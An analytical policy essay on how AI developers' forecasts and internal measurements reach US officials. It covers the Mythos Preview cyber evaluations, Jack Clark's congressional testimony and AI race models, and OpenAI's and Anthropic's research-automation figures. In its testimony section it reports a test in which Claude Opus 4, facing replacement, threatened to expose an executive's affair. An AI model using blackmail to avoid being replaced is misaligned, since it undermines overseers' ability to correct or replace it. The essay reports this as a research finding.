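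The advance in hacking turned out to be large by most standards. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and the British government's AI Security Institute published its test results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The institute had built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 out of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. It also succeeded on 73% of a set of expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could complete before April 2025.

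The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had been given access to the network, but could not say for sure whether it could attack well-defended ones. The test also included only ten attempts, so a model that succeeded in three could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. According to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026), the Institute reported in May that a newer version had succeeded in 6 out of 10 attempts, and in 3 out of 10 on a second simulation that no model had finished before.

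This capability had arrived by April 2026, 33 months after the Senate hearing and within the two to three years Amodei had forecast. A simulation cannot show that anyone will misuse it on a grand scale, but his forecast of what AI would be able to do has been far more accurate for hacking than for biology, which he had emphasized. An official who followed his emphasis and put the whole budget into biosecurity would have been poorly prepared for 2026. The broad testing programme Amodei recommended would have covered both risks.

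Specialists were surprised here too, this time because progress was faster than they expected. In November 2025 the Institute estimated that AI's hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" even the faster trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

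### What officials heard before the announcement

Anthropic warned the government before it told the public. On 29 March, nine days before the announcement, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that the company was privately telling top officials that its unreleased model made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. Fortune (2026) wrote on 10 April that the warnings had begun at least a month earlier. heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout* reported that Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a call about AI security with the heads of leading technology companies about a week before the announcement.

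Anthropic publicly acknowledged "ongoing discussions with US government officials" about the model's offensive and defensive abilities, in a post quoted in Technology Magazine's *Inside the Talks Between Anthropic CEO and the White House*. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported that a company official listed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks, among the agencies Anthropic had briefed.

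These briefings reported that the model had found serious flaws in nearly every operating system during testing, and they also forecast attacks. The phrase "much more likely" again included no probability, but the forecast covered only the rest of the year, so officials could find out fairly soon whether it was right.

A briefing is of limited use to an agency that cannot try the model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more than 40 companies and organizations so they could repair their systems, but two weeks after the announcement CISA still did not have it. The National Security Agency had it, even though the Defense Department, which oversees the agency, had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". CISA got full access only around June, and Defense One (2026) reported that the White House had still not set clear parameters for using the model. Washington Technology's *Anthropic held cyberthreat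 briefings with agency CIOs last month* (2026) reports that Anthropic held sessions for the chief information officers of federal agencies on 7 and 8 May, a month after the announcement. It also reports that Anthropic briefed members of the House Homeland Security Committee later that month.

More notice from Anthropic would not have solved all of these problems. The administration had already cut CISA's resources, and its feud with the company made Mythos an awkward subject for officials. But even agencies on good terms with the developer would struggle to arrange access, write guidance and repair old government systems in a matter of weeks.

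### From Mythos to the August framework

The White House stepped up work across several agencies within days of learning about the model, according to *Anthropic's Mythos puts DC, Wall Street on high alert* (2026), an article from The Hill that appears on QOSHE. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order setting out a voluntary arrangement for companies to show the government their newest models before release, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours*.

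The order stated that it did not authorize mandatory licences for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to two more Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the public lost access to them. People familiar with the talks told Bloomberg, in an account carried by Fortune (2026), that officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It received approval for a broad release in July.

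In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework but declined to publish it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies can no longer treat the arrangement as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is a firm critic of President Trump, though it concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether it includes questions about what companies expect to build next. The order concerned models nearly ready for release, so officials may be getting earlier demonstrations but no forecasts.

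### Whether the demonstration made the difference

The Center for American Progress says Mythos triggered the June order, and the timing supports this. Amodei had been warning officials about dangerous capabilities since 2023. The second Trump administration mostly removed AI rules in its first year, then issued an order within two months of the Mythos announcement. The Hill wrote that the announcement followed years of warnings but "seemingly landed differently".

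This is an inference from the sequence of events. GPT-5.5 had also beaten the expected trend, so officials may have been reacting to the whole industry. Some may have been reacting to what Mythos did to their own computers. On 24 June, Capacity's *Anthropic Mythos test finds flaws in classified US government systems within hours* (2026) relayed an Associated Press report that the model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems during a test. If the officials who drafted the order already knew about the test results, those probably impressed them more than anything Anthropic had published.

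Officials also did not wait for public proof. The warnings in March and the call with company heads came before the announcement, when most of the government had only the company's account of what the model could do. In 2026, unlike in 2023, an agency could ask to see the model and check Anthropic's warning.

Earlier forecasts probably deserve some credit too. The AI Security Institute has tracked AI's hacking ability since 2023, and two years before Mythos the best models could barely complete beginner's exercises. Building harder tests then made sense only to people who expected models to improve a great deal. Without those tests, Britain would have had to take Anthropic's word about Mythos Preview. In America, the Commerce Department's testing centre, which Anthropic had asked the White House to preserve in 2025, was reportedly testing the model by April.

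Sceptics can check a demonstration more easily than a forecast, but the Mythos case shows that a demonstration may leave little time before rivals catch up. By mid-May, five weeks after the announcement, the AI Security Institute was already comparing Mythos with GPT-5.5. Anthropic also decided who could use the model and when. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the most striking thing was how much everyone depended on a few private actors who do not answer to the public.

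A few weeks of notice may be tolerable for hacking, because defenders can use the same model to find flaws, which they can often fix quickly. Such short notice would be much worse for biology, because new vaccines and better detection could take years. If a trial showed next year that novices with AI could make a dangerous virus, people with bad intentions might already have a comparable model. Officials therefore most need early forecasts of the dangers that take longest to defend against, which are also the ones nobody can safely demonstrate in full.

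A biosecurity agency cannot work out what to test for from a date for transformative AI, and a labour department has little use for a forecast about biology. A developer with views on both should share both, especially since Amodei's emphasis in 2023 shows how easily a company can rank the dangers wrongly. The developer could also make the forecast about biology much easier to check. In 2023, for example, Amodei could have told senators there was a 30% chance that by July 2026 novices with an unprotected model would complete a specified set of laboratory tasks at twice the rate of novices with only the internet. A larger version of Hong's trial, using 2026 models, could then have tested that claim directly.

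## Testimony to the House China committee and the risk of speeding a race

On 25 June 2025, Jack Clark, co-founder and head of policy at Anthropic, told a congressional committee when he expected powerful AI to arrive. The House Select Committee on the Strategic Competition Between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party had called the hearing to discuss how America could stay ahead. Critics who fear that early warnings speed up a race worry most about audiences like this one.

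### One witness, several dates

In his written statement, *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) said cautiously that powerful AI "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". The word "buildable" makes the claim weaker still, since a company may be able to build a system and decide not to. He described powerful AI only as a major advance on existing systems and "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", without giving the four-part definition that Anthropic had sent the White House in March.

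The hearing transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (House Select Committee on China, 2025), shows that Clark opened with almost the same sentence but became more definite under questioning. When Representative Darin LaHood asked about a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, Clark replied that the end of 2026 "is when we expect truly transformative technology to arrive". He then told Representative Seth Moulton that very powerful systems would come in "single-digit years", which could mean any time up to 2034. He told Representative Jill Tokuda that if Anthropic was right, such systems would exist in "several years". Near the end he told Representative Ro Khanna, without qualification, that powerful AI "arrives at the end of 2026 or early 2027".

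All of these answers could be consistent with a single forecast, such as an even chance by early 2027 with the remaining probability spread over the following years. But no member asked Clark how likely he thought any of his dates were, and he didn't volunteer an estimate.

### What Clark asked for, and what members heard

Clark's two main points were that America could win the race to build powerful AI and that winning would not be enough unless it also got safety right. He recommended stronger controls on chip exports to China, more federal capacity to test models, and faster adoption of AI by federal agencies, especially in intelligence. He also repeated Anthropic's request for 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027.

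Clark's main example of danger was an experiment in which Claude Opus 4, playing an assistant at a fictional company, sometimes threatened to expose an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. Models from other major developers behaved similarly in tests. Clark told the committee that "we can manage it at home, but can't manage it in China". The remark made a problem with the technology sound like a reason to build it before China did, even though the model in the experiment was American.

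Several members drew that conclusion. Representative Dusty Johnson said the testimony had probably "scared the hell out of" many of his colleagues, and that America had to win. He then asked whether getting safety right might make America lose. Clark answered that he saw no trade-off so far, because safer products sell better, as cars with seat belts and airbags do. Yet when Khanna later asked whether some high-risk uses of AI should require independent checks, Clark said the question illustrated the challenge of weighing safety against moving as quickly as possible. He thought it was too early to decide on mandatory testing, but he wanted standard national security tests to exist within a year, before powerful AI arrived.

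Representative Ritchie Torres wanted America to pursue AI dominance with the "fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project", and said the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. He asked Clark whether the analogy was false. Clark said it was partly wrong, because private companies had developed frontier AI, but he approved of how the project had concentrated resources inside the United States. He missed a good opportunity to say that haste could be dangerous. When Representative Nathaniel Moran asked for the most important thing America was failing to do to win, Clark put electricity first, computing power second and safety standards third.

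Other members took the danger as a reason for caution. Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, had opened with a clip from *The Matrix* and announced that he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and obey the laws that apply to people. Representative Neal Dunn, a Republican, asked about the blackmail experiment, and the answer did not much reassure him. Moulton wanted an international agreement like the Geneva Conventions, although he also wanted America to win. In *Congress Asks Better Questions*, thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's view that this was the most serious discussion of AGI Congress had ever held, but complains that members were still obsessed with beating China.

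### From a date to a race

An official who accepts Clark's date would also need to believe three things to support a crash programme that puts speed ahead of safety. These are that the first country to build powerful AI gains a lasting advantage, that a rival is close enough to get there first, and that safety work slows development. Someone who rejects any one of them has much less reason to hurry. Clark denied that safety work slows development, but his talk of winning encouraged the belief that coming first was decisive.

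The danger grows if the rival country responds by speeding up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. This is one of their reasons for disputing the assumption, common among people who favour racing, that countries face a prisoner's dilemma in which each is better off racing whatever the other does. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy and would make it much harder for America and China to cooperate on safety research.

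*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of such a race, in which several teams try to build the first transformative AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that harms everyone equally.

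Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which measures how much it minds losing. At enmity 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 it sees a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability. The leader wants to be as safe as possible, but if it is too careful, the other team can overtake it by taking more risk. In equilibrium, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

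When the leader is ahead by 0.4 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety of 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. To overtake it, the other team would have to cut its own safety to zero, which guarantees a disaster and gains it nothing. At enmity 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls to 20%. The other team could win by choosing a safety just below 0.4, which would be worth about 0.4 to it, but letting the leader win is worth just as much (an 80% chance of an outcome it values at 0.5), so it has no reason to take the risk.

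This model offers some support for Clark's export controls. If they increased the lead from 0.4 to 0.6 at enmity 1, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 40%. But controls can make countries more hostile. If they increased the lead by the same amount while raising enmity from 0.5 to 1, the chance of disaster would double, from 20% to 40%. The calculation assumes that the leader spends its extra lead on safety, which a company under commercial pressure might not do.

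### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when no team knows any team's capability (including its own), when each knows only its own, and when everyone knows everything. They drew each team's capability at random between zero and a fixed maximum. A higher maximum means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

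| Maximum capability | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest in every row, because a team that doesn't know where it stands gains little from taking risks. When each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners, but a weak team wins only if its rival is also weak. Full knowledge is dangerous when the teams are close in capability. It can still be safer than each team knowing only its own capability, as in the second row, so the model does not imply that governments should always know less.

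A later model further weakens the case for secrecy. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) allowed for luck, so the team with the higher score is more likely, but not certain, to win. They used "decisiveness" to mean how much a small lead matters in a race. Under their formula, a score advantage of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 1, 73% at 10, and over 99% at 50. Armstrong's model is the extreme case, in which even the slightest advantage guarantees victory.

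Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high, above about 6 in their main simulation. Below that, public knowledge is safer because a country that can see it is far behind has little reason to take risks.

They also found that a democracy takes more risks when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, if the autocracy cares less about disasters. Clark may be right that democracies would build better AI, but a race with China could make American AI less safe than it would otherwise be.

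Both models concern what rivals know about capability, and neither includes an arrival date. Applying them to Clark's forecast is therefore an inference, and it could support either conclusion about whether the forecast speeds a race.

A footnote in *Racing to the Precipice* gives one reason to think that a near date adds to the danger. In 2013, AI developers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build, so they were effectively ignorant of their own capability. That ignorance was protective, and a convincing forecast that existing methods will succeed within two years removes some of it. Emery-Xu and colleagues also suggest that states which expect rapid progress are likely to see a race as more decisive, and they warn that giving in to unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress could add needless risk.

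But a near date might also persuade a country to give up. A country two years behind has little hope of catching up by cutting corners if the race will end in one year, though it might have a good chance if the race lasted ten. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of technology races, a country that is not very capable holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader.

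The models apply most directly to a different part of Clark's testimony. He reported that on some national security tests, DeepSeek's R1 models were about six months behind the American frontier when they came out. If that was right, and six months was a large gap, America had some time to spend on safety. Clark used the result to argue that the government should design and run its own national security tests. No member asked him what America might do with the six months.

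Models differ on whether it would help to describe the danger along with the date. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the players race however large the catastrophe is, because it would hit them all no matter who caused it and so gives none of them a reason to let another go first. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which a high enough risk rules out endless racing, and hidden capabilities make it harder for rivals to keep to a moderate pace. Johnson's reaction at the hearing looked more like the first model, since he was frightened and wanted to win.

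### Races that outlasted their reasons

The closest historical parallel to a developer's warning is the letter Albert Einstein signed in 1939 to warn President Roosevelt that extremely powerful atomic bombs might be possible and that Germany might be interested in them. Einstein later said that if he had known Germany would fail to build one, he "would have done nothing for the bomb" (Newsweek, 1947, quoted by Emery-Xu and colleagues).

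In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say when a bomb might be ready. American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942, the United States could accurately forecast how much longer a bomb would take, and the government was putting far more money into the project. Calculations later showed that the first test was unlikely to ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Edward Teller still worried that it might, but the government went ahead.

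This fits the fear that a believable date speeds up a race. But the United States had entered the war by 1942, which would have increased spending on weapons anyway, so it is unclear from this case how much the forecast contributed.

In the missile race of the 1950s, the United States overestimated its rival. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds by 1959. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, the Soviet Union had four intercontinental missiles and the United States had 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible information about Soviet capability might have prevented the build-up. This suggests that a company should be especially careful when telling officials how close China is in AI development, because officials may act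 on an inflated estimate for years before anyone can correct it.

Correcting the mistake did not end either race. The United States had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, four years after it learned how few the Soviet Union had. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who noted that the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. A developer that sets off a race by predicting that transformative AI will arrive soon may not be able to stop it by pushing back the forecast.

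### Governments that were racing already

Defenders of early warnings reply that Washington needed no encouragement to race. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published its *2024 Report to Congress* in November 2024. As MeriTalk reported, the first of its 32 recommendations was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, which it defined as AI at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. This is almost exactly the response that critics fear. But the report came out seven months before Clark testified, and also before Anthropic's March letter, so neither can have caused the recommendation, though earlier predictions from the industry may have contributed.

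Axios (2025) found broad support in both parties for outcompeting China, while neither Congress nor the administration intended to regulate AI much. Congress had earlier instructed the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence to maintain America's advantage in AI. A week before Clark spoke, the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Calls Hearing on Securing America's Edge* (2025) advertised a hearing on the "AI Arms Race". The chairman, John Moolenaar, declared a new Cold War in his opening statement, before any witness had given a date.

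This reply defends Clark fairly well. Torres did not mention 2026 when he called for a new Manhattan Project, and Johnson was responding mainly to the other two witnesses when he said America had to win. The White House's Action Plan, which came out a month later, contained no crash programme to build AGI.

But a government that is already racing can still speed up. Members who wanted to beat China over the next decade might have accepted a year of safety testing, but they would be much less likely to accept it if they thought the race would end in 18 months. The reply is also weaker for countries that have not yet decided to race.

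### Who speaks if developers stay silent

If Clark had declined to give a date, the hearing would have gone ahead without him or with vaguer testimony from Anthropic. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, told members he worried more that America would move too slowly because it was preoccupied with everything that could go wrong. He suspected that nobody in China was discussing the risks in a similar way. With only witnesses like him, members would have heard less about the blackmail experiment and the dangers of letting AI design its successors.

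The third witness, Mark Beall of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, warned of a near and dangerous technology without recommending only speed. He distinguished commercial and military competition with China from the development of superintelligence, which he called a race of "humanity against time". He wanted America to compete hard commercially and militarily. But if very powerful and uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he wanted a narrow dialogue with China about reducing the risks, supported by some means of verification. He also asked Congress for a classified programme to test models for signs that people might lose control of them.

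Beall's proposal was vague about what the two countries might agree to, and Mahnken thought they were very far from any agreement because so much about AI was still uncertain. *The IAEA Solution* analyses one possible bargain, in which the country that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, but when the rewards of leading are high, whether it works depends on how far ahead the leader is. A developer could therefore help officials judge whether such an offer made sense by giving them an honest estimate of that lead.

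Clark was less forthcoming about restraint. Before the hearing, he told Semafor that there was "a whole pile of other work" for America to do besides winning (*Beating China in AI is half the battle*, 2025), but most of his specific requests at the hearing would also have helped America win. Moulton ran out of time before Clark could comment on an international agreement and asked for a written answer. Clark gave it in *Questions for the Record* (2025) on 10 September, 11 weeks later, when far fewer people were paying attention. When Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic testified to a Senate committee in December, the point he most wanted senators to remember was that access to advanced chips could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025). Leading developers' calls to slow down did not get much attention until 2026.

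A company may have good reasons for starting with export controls, which are easier to pass than a treaty and could allow more time for safety work. But unless the company says how else that time should be used, officials will reasonably assume it is for building faster.

### Wording and audience

Clark could have lowered the risk without hiding his forecast, most of all by giving probabilities. An official who hears that transformative technology is expected by the end of 2026 may feel there is only time to rush. One who hears that the chance is 20% has good reason to build a testing programme but much less reason to abandon safety rules, since there is an 80% chance that cutting corners to win by that date would prove needless.

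He could also have kept his estimate of when powerful AI would arrive apart from any claim about who would benefit. It is far from obvious that the first country to build a system it can't control has won anything. With invented percentages, his statement might have run like this:

> We think there is a 20% chance that powerful AI will be possible by the end of 2026 and a 60% chance by the end of 2030. On some of our tests, DeepSeek is about six months behind. No developer in either country knows how to make such a system reliably safe. We want Congress to fund tests now and to decide what we must do if a model fails them. If every leading model fails, America should be ready to discuss a joint slowdown with China.

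Members could still have replied that America must win, but they would have had a specific alternative to argue against, and the record would have included it alongside the date.

The choice of audience also matters, though a company can't fully control it. A committee created to study competition with China will naturally ask about competition, while a labour or science committee would probably ask about other things. A developer that testifies to the China committee could give the same forecast to several other committees in the same month, so that officials planning for job losses or model testing don't first hear it as an argument about beating China.

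Replacing public testimony with private briefings would be a poor solution, because a closed session with defence officials could produce the same rush with nobody present to argue for caution. Private briefings make more sense for sensitive evidence about a rival's capability, where a government can check the company's claims against its own intelligence.

Chinese officials can also read a public transcript. Rivals normally learn what a developer's newest systems can do only after a delay. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this delay in its model of an AI race, and testimony may shorten it. In June 2025, a reader in Beijing would have learned that one of America's leading developers expected transformative AI within 18 months, wanted to cut off China's chip supply, and said its goal was to "win the race and make technology that can be relied on". Only Beall's testimony suggested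 that the two countries might talk.

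## OpenAI's dated research goals and Anthropic's automation index

A developer that doesn't want to predict when transformative AI will arrive can instead tell officials what it is trying to build, or how much of its own research AI already does. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met a research goal it set the previous autumn. Eleven days later, Anthropic published an index of how much of its research Claude was leading. Both statements have an advantage over most of the forecasts officials had heard until then, because they don't depend on what a witness meant by "could" or "expect".

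### An intern by September, a researcher by March 2028

In October 2025, Sam Altman gave OpenAI until September 2026 to build an intern-level AI research assistant and until March 2028 to build a more capable AI researcher. OpenAI calls these goals, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* described Altman as "predicting" them. An official who followed the story in the press could easily have taken March 2028 for a forecast.

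OpenAI announced on 6 September, in *Research acceleration* (2026), that it had met the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that does clearly specified research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition specifies no success rate and no limit on how much direction the person may give. A system that finished a fifth of its three-day tasks, with a researcher correcting it every few hours, would arguably qualify.

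OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its coding agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

This is consistent with the claim, since human interns need correcting too, but it shows that the claim is modest. Eight hours is one working day, and OpenAI found that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so people probably intervene more often in tasks that take several days. The figure also covers only successful tasks. If agents had succeeded at 60% of the tasks and needed help with 55% of those successes, they would have finished 27% of all tasks on their own.

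Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set and defined the goal, taken the measurements and published the grade, and that its evidence was mostly about spending. Both criticisms are fair. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at customers' prices, and OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. eWeek cautioned that the second figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Hours an agent spends on a hopeless approach add as much to the total as hours spent solving the problem.

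Still, OpenAI published several findings that made its achievement look smaller. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' output. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but OpenAI noted that its computing power had also grown, and it expected overall progress to lag behind measures like this one. OpenAI was much more candid here than in its two submissions to the White House in 2025.

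### What a goal tells an official

OpenAI gave no odds of meeting its March 2028 research goal and wrote only that it was making "strong progress", so officials can't tell whether it expects to meet the date or chose an ambitious one to make people work harder.

OpenAI's success with the intern is mild evidence that it sets goals it can reach. But this is a single success that OpenAI graded itself, and the next goal, an automated researcher, is vaguer and probably much harder. OpenAI describes the automated researcher as a system that can work under human supervision to further progress on deep learning and alignment. That could cover what its agents were already doing in August 2026, or it could require a system that runs a research programme for months. If OpenAI claims success in 2028, critics will therefore have trouble showing that it is wrong.

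Officials can learn from a company's goals what it is trying to do, and for some purposes that is enough. Altman announced the goal of an automated researcher 29 months before its target date, which is long enough to set up a two-year testing programme. Officials can ask how OpenAI plans to supervise such a system, and what would make it postpone the date, without knowing whether it will succeed.

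OpenAI was vague about what would make it postpone its goals. It wrote that it did not yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with little or no human help. It promised to slow or stop work if it found a risk unacceptable. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a separate post calling for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The two positions are compatible, but officials would have learned more if OpenAI had named the conditions under which it would give up its March 2028 target.

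The figures in OpenAI's post that may be most useful to a regulator show how its use of computing power changed after it restricted one model. On 7 August, OpenAI confined work on its Astra model to more secure research environments, after early evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but the amount used for other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the training work OpenAI analysed. They also imply that the total fell by only about 2%, which would matter to a government hoping to slow AI development by restricting one model.

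### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic's index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the upper levels. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, it would identify a problem, decide what to do, and then build, test and deploy the solution.

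By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work but was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured. Anthropic based the ratings on internal records, including Slack messages, and acknowledged using its own models to rate the work.

The index is therefore not independent. Anthropic had reason to want a high figure for AL4, because it was preparing to sell shares, and a figure of zero for AL5, because full autonomy worries regulators most. These incentives don't show that the ratings are wrong. Rating written records is probably better than asking staff how productive they feel, because someone else can rate the same records again. The rise is also more trustworthy than the figure for either month. A rater that always scored too high would inflate both figures, but it could hardly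 turn a flat trend into a rise from 1% to 26%, provided Anthropic used the same rater and instructions throughout.

Even perfect ratings would not show how much faster the research was going. Suppose the percentages refer to the time people would need to do the work alone, with Claude leading 26%, collaborating on 64% and doing little in the remaining 10%. If Claude saves 90% of the human time on tasks it leads and half on tasks where it collaborates, the work takes 44.6% of the original time, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. If collaboration saves only 20%, the headline figure is still 26%, but the work takes 63.8% of the original time and research goes about 1.6 times as fast. The real gain would be smaller in both cases, because researchers also have to wait for experiments to run.

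The trend is also hard to extend, because the figures for February and August fit more than one growth pattern. If the share of work Claude leads keeps growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 100% by early 2028, but if it keeps multiplying by 26 every six months, it would reach 100% by November 2026. Even at 100%, a person would still be supervising every task.

Claude was not fully autonomous anywhere, and METR's investigation supports this finding. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advanced mainly with AI's help and not through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though METR saw signs that such contributions would soon matter more. But a government that waited for the first AL5 task could miss most of the acceleration. In its May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR had objected that the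 company overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

Anthropic published other measurements with the index, including the share of its AI R&D computing power that went to safety work. Mint reported that this was about 6% in one week of July. A single week is too little to judge by, especially when the company picks the week. An official who saw the figure every month could tell whether safety work was keeping up with the rest of AI R&D, which a forecast of powerful AI would not show.

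### Several speed-ups at one company

In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had made the case for publishing internal data. It argued that public benchmarks show a lot about what models can do but not how much AI is speeding up AI development. That is right, but the internal data can support very different conclusions.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure, assuming that each line of code was as good and as concise as before. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Some of his colleagues disagreed. His conclusion depends heavily on the assumption about the code, because an AI that writes three lines where a person would write one triples the line count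 without tripling the work done.

Staff estimates of their individual gains have risen even faster, from an average of four times in April to about 12 times in October among people using Anthropic's most capable internal model. The Indian Express reported that the October figure was double what staff had said a few months earlier, when they were using Mythos 5. METR treated the October answers as very weak evidence. People had put little effort into answering the informal Slack polls, and a gain for one person does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

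| Measure | Result | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI R&D that Claude leads, August 2026 | 26% | Anthropic, using its own models |
| Code merged per day, against 2021–2024 | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Researchers' output, from coding agents alone | More than 2 times | Kwa, from the code figure |
| Staff members' own productivity, October 2026 | About 12 times | Informal staff polls |
| Growth in capability scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate | METR, from Anthropic's index of test results |
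| Improvement on well-specified tasks, October 2026 | About 2 times the earlier rate | METR, overall judgment |

If an official heard only one of these numbers, their expectations could depend heavily on which one. METR's overall judgment is the best guide to the pace of progress, because its staff had access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Infobae reported that they still thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The capability index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. But progress could accelerate further as AI takes over more kinds of research work.

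The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. Anthropic had put it at 1.7 times in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models. A company can therefore publish an accurate number for its released models and still leave officials with information that is several months out of date.

### A threshold at two

A measurement is more useful to a government if the company says in advance which result would worry it. Anthropic has done this in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its published rules for managing dangerous capabilities. According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version effective from July 2026 counts the company's progress as dramatically accelerated under two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect capabilities to improve twice as fast as their fastest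 sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation of the research must plausibly be the cause.

In its share prospectus, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thought the company had already met it. She works at METR but took no part in its investigation and did not see the unredacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that these models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

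People will disagree when the threshold is two and the best estimate is 1.9, with an uncertainty range extending well above two. Anthropic could report in good faith that it hadn't crossed the threshold while METR thought it plausible that it had. A company just below its own threshold also has a reason to wait for another month of data. It would be better to tell officials the whole range as soon as its upper end reaches two, so that they could start preparing while researchers argued about the central estimate.

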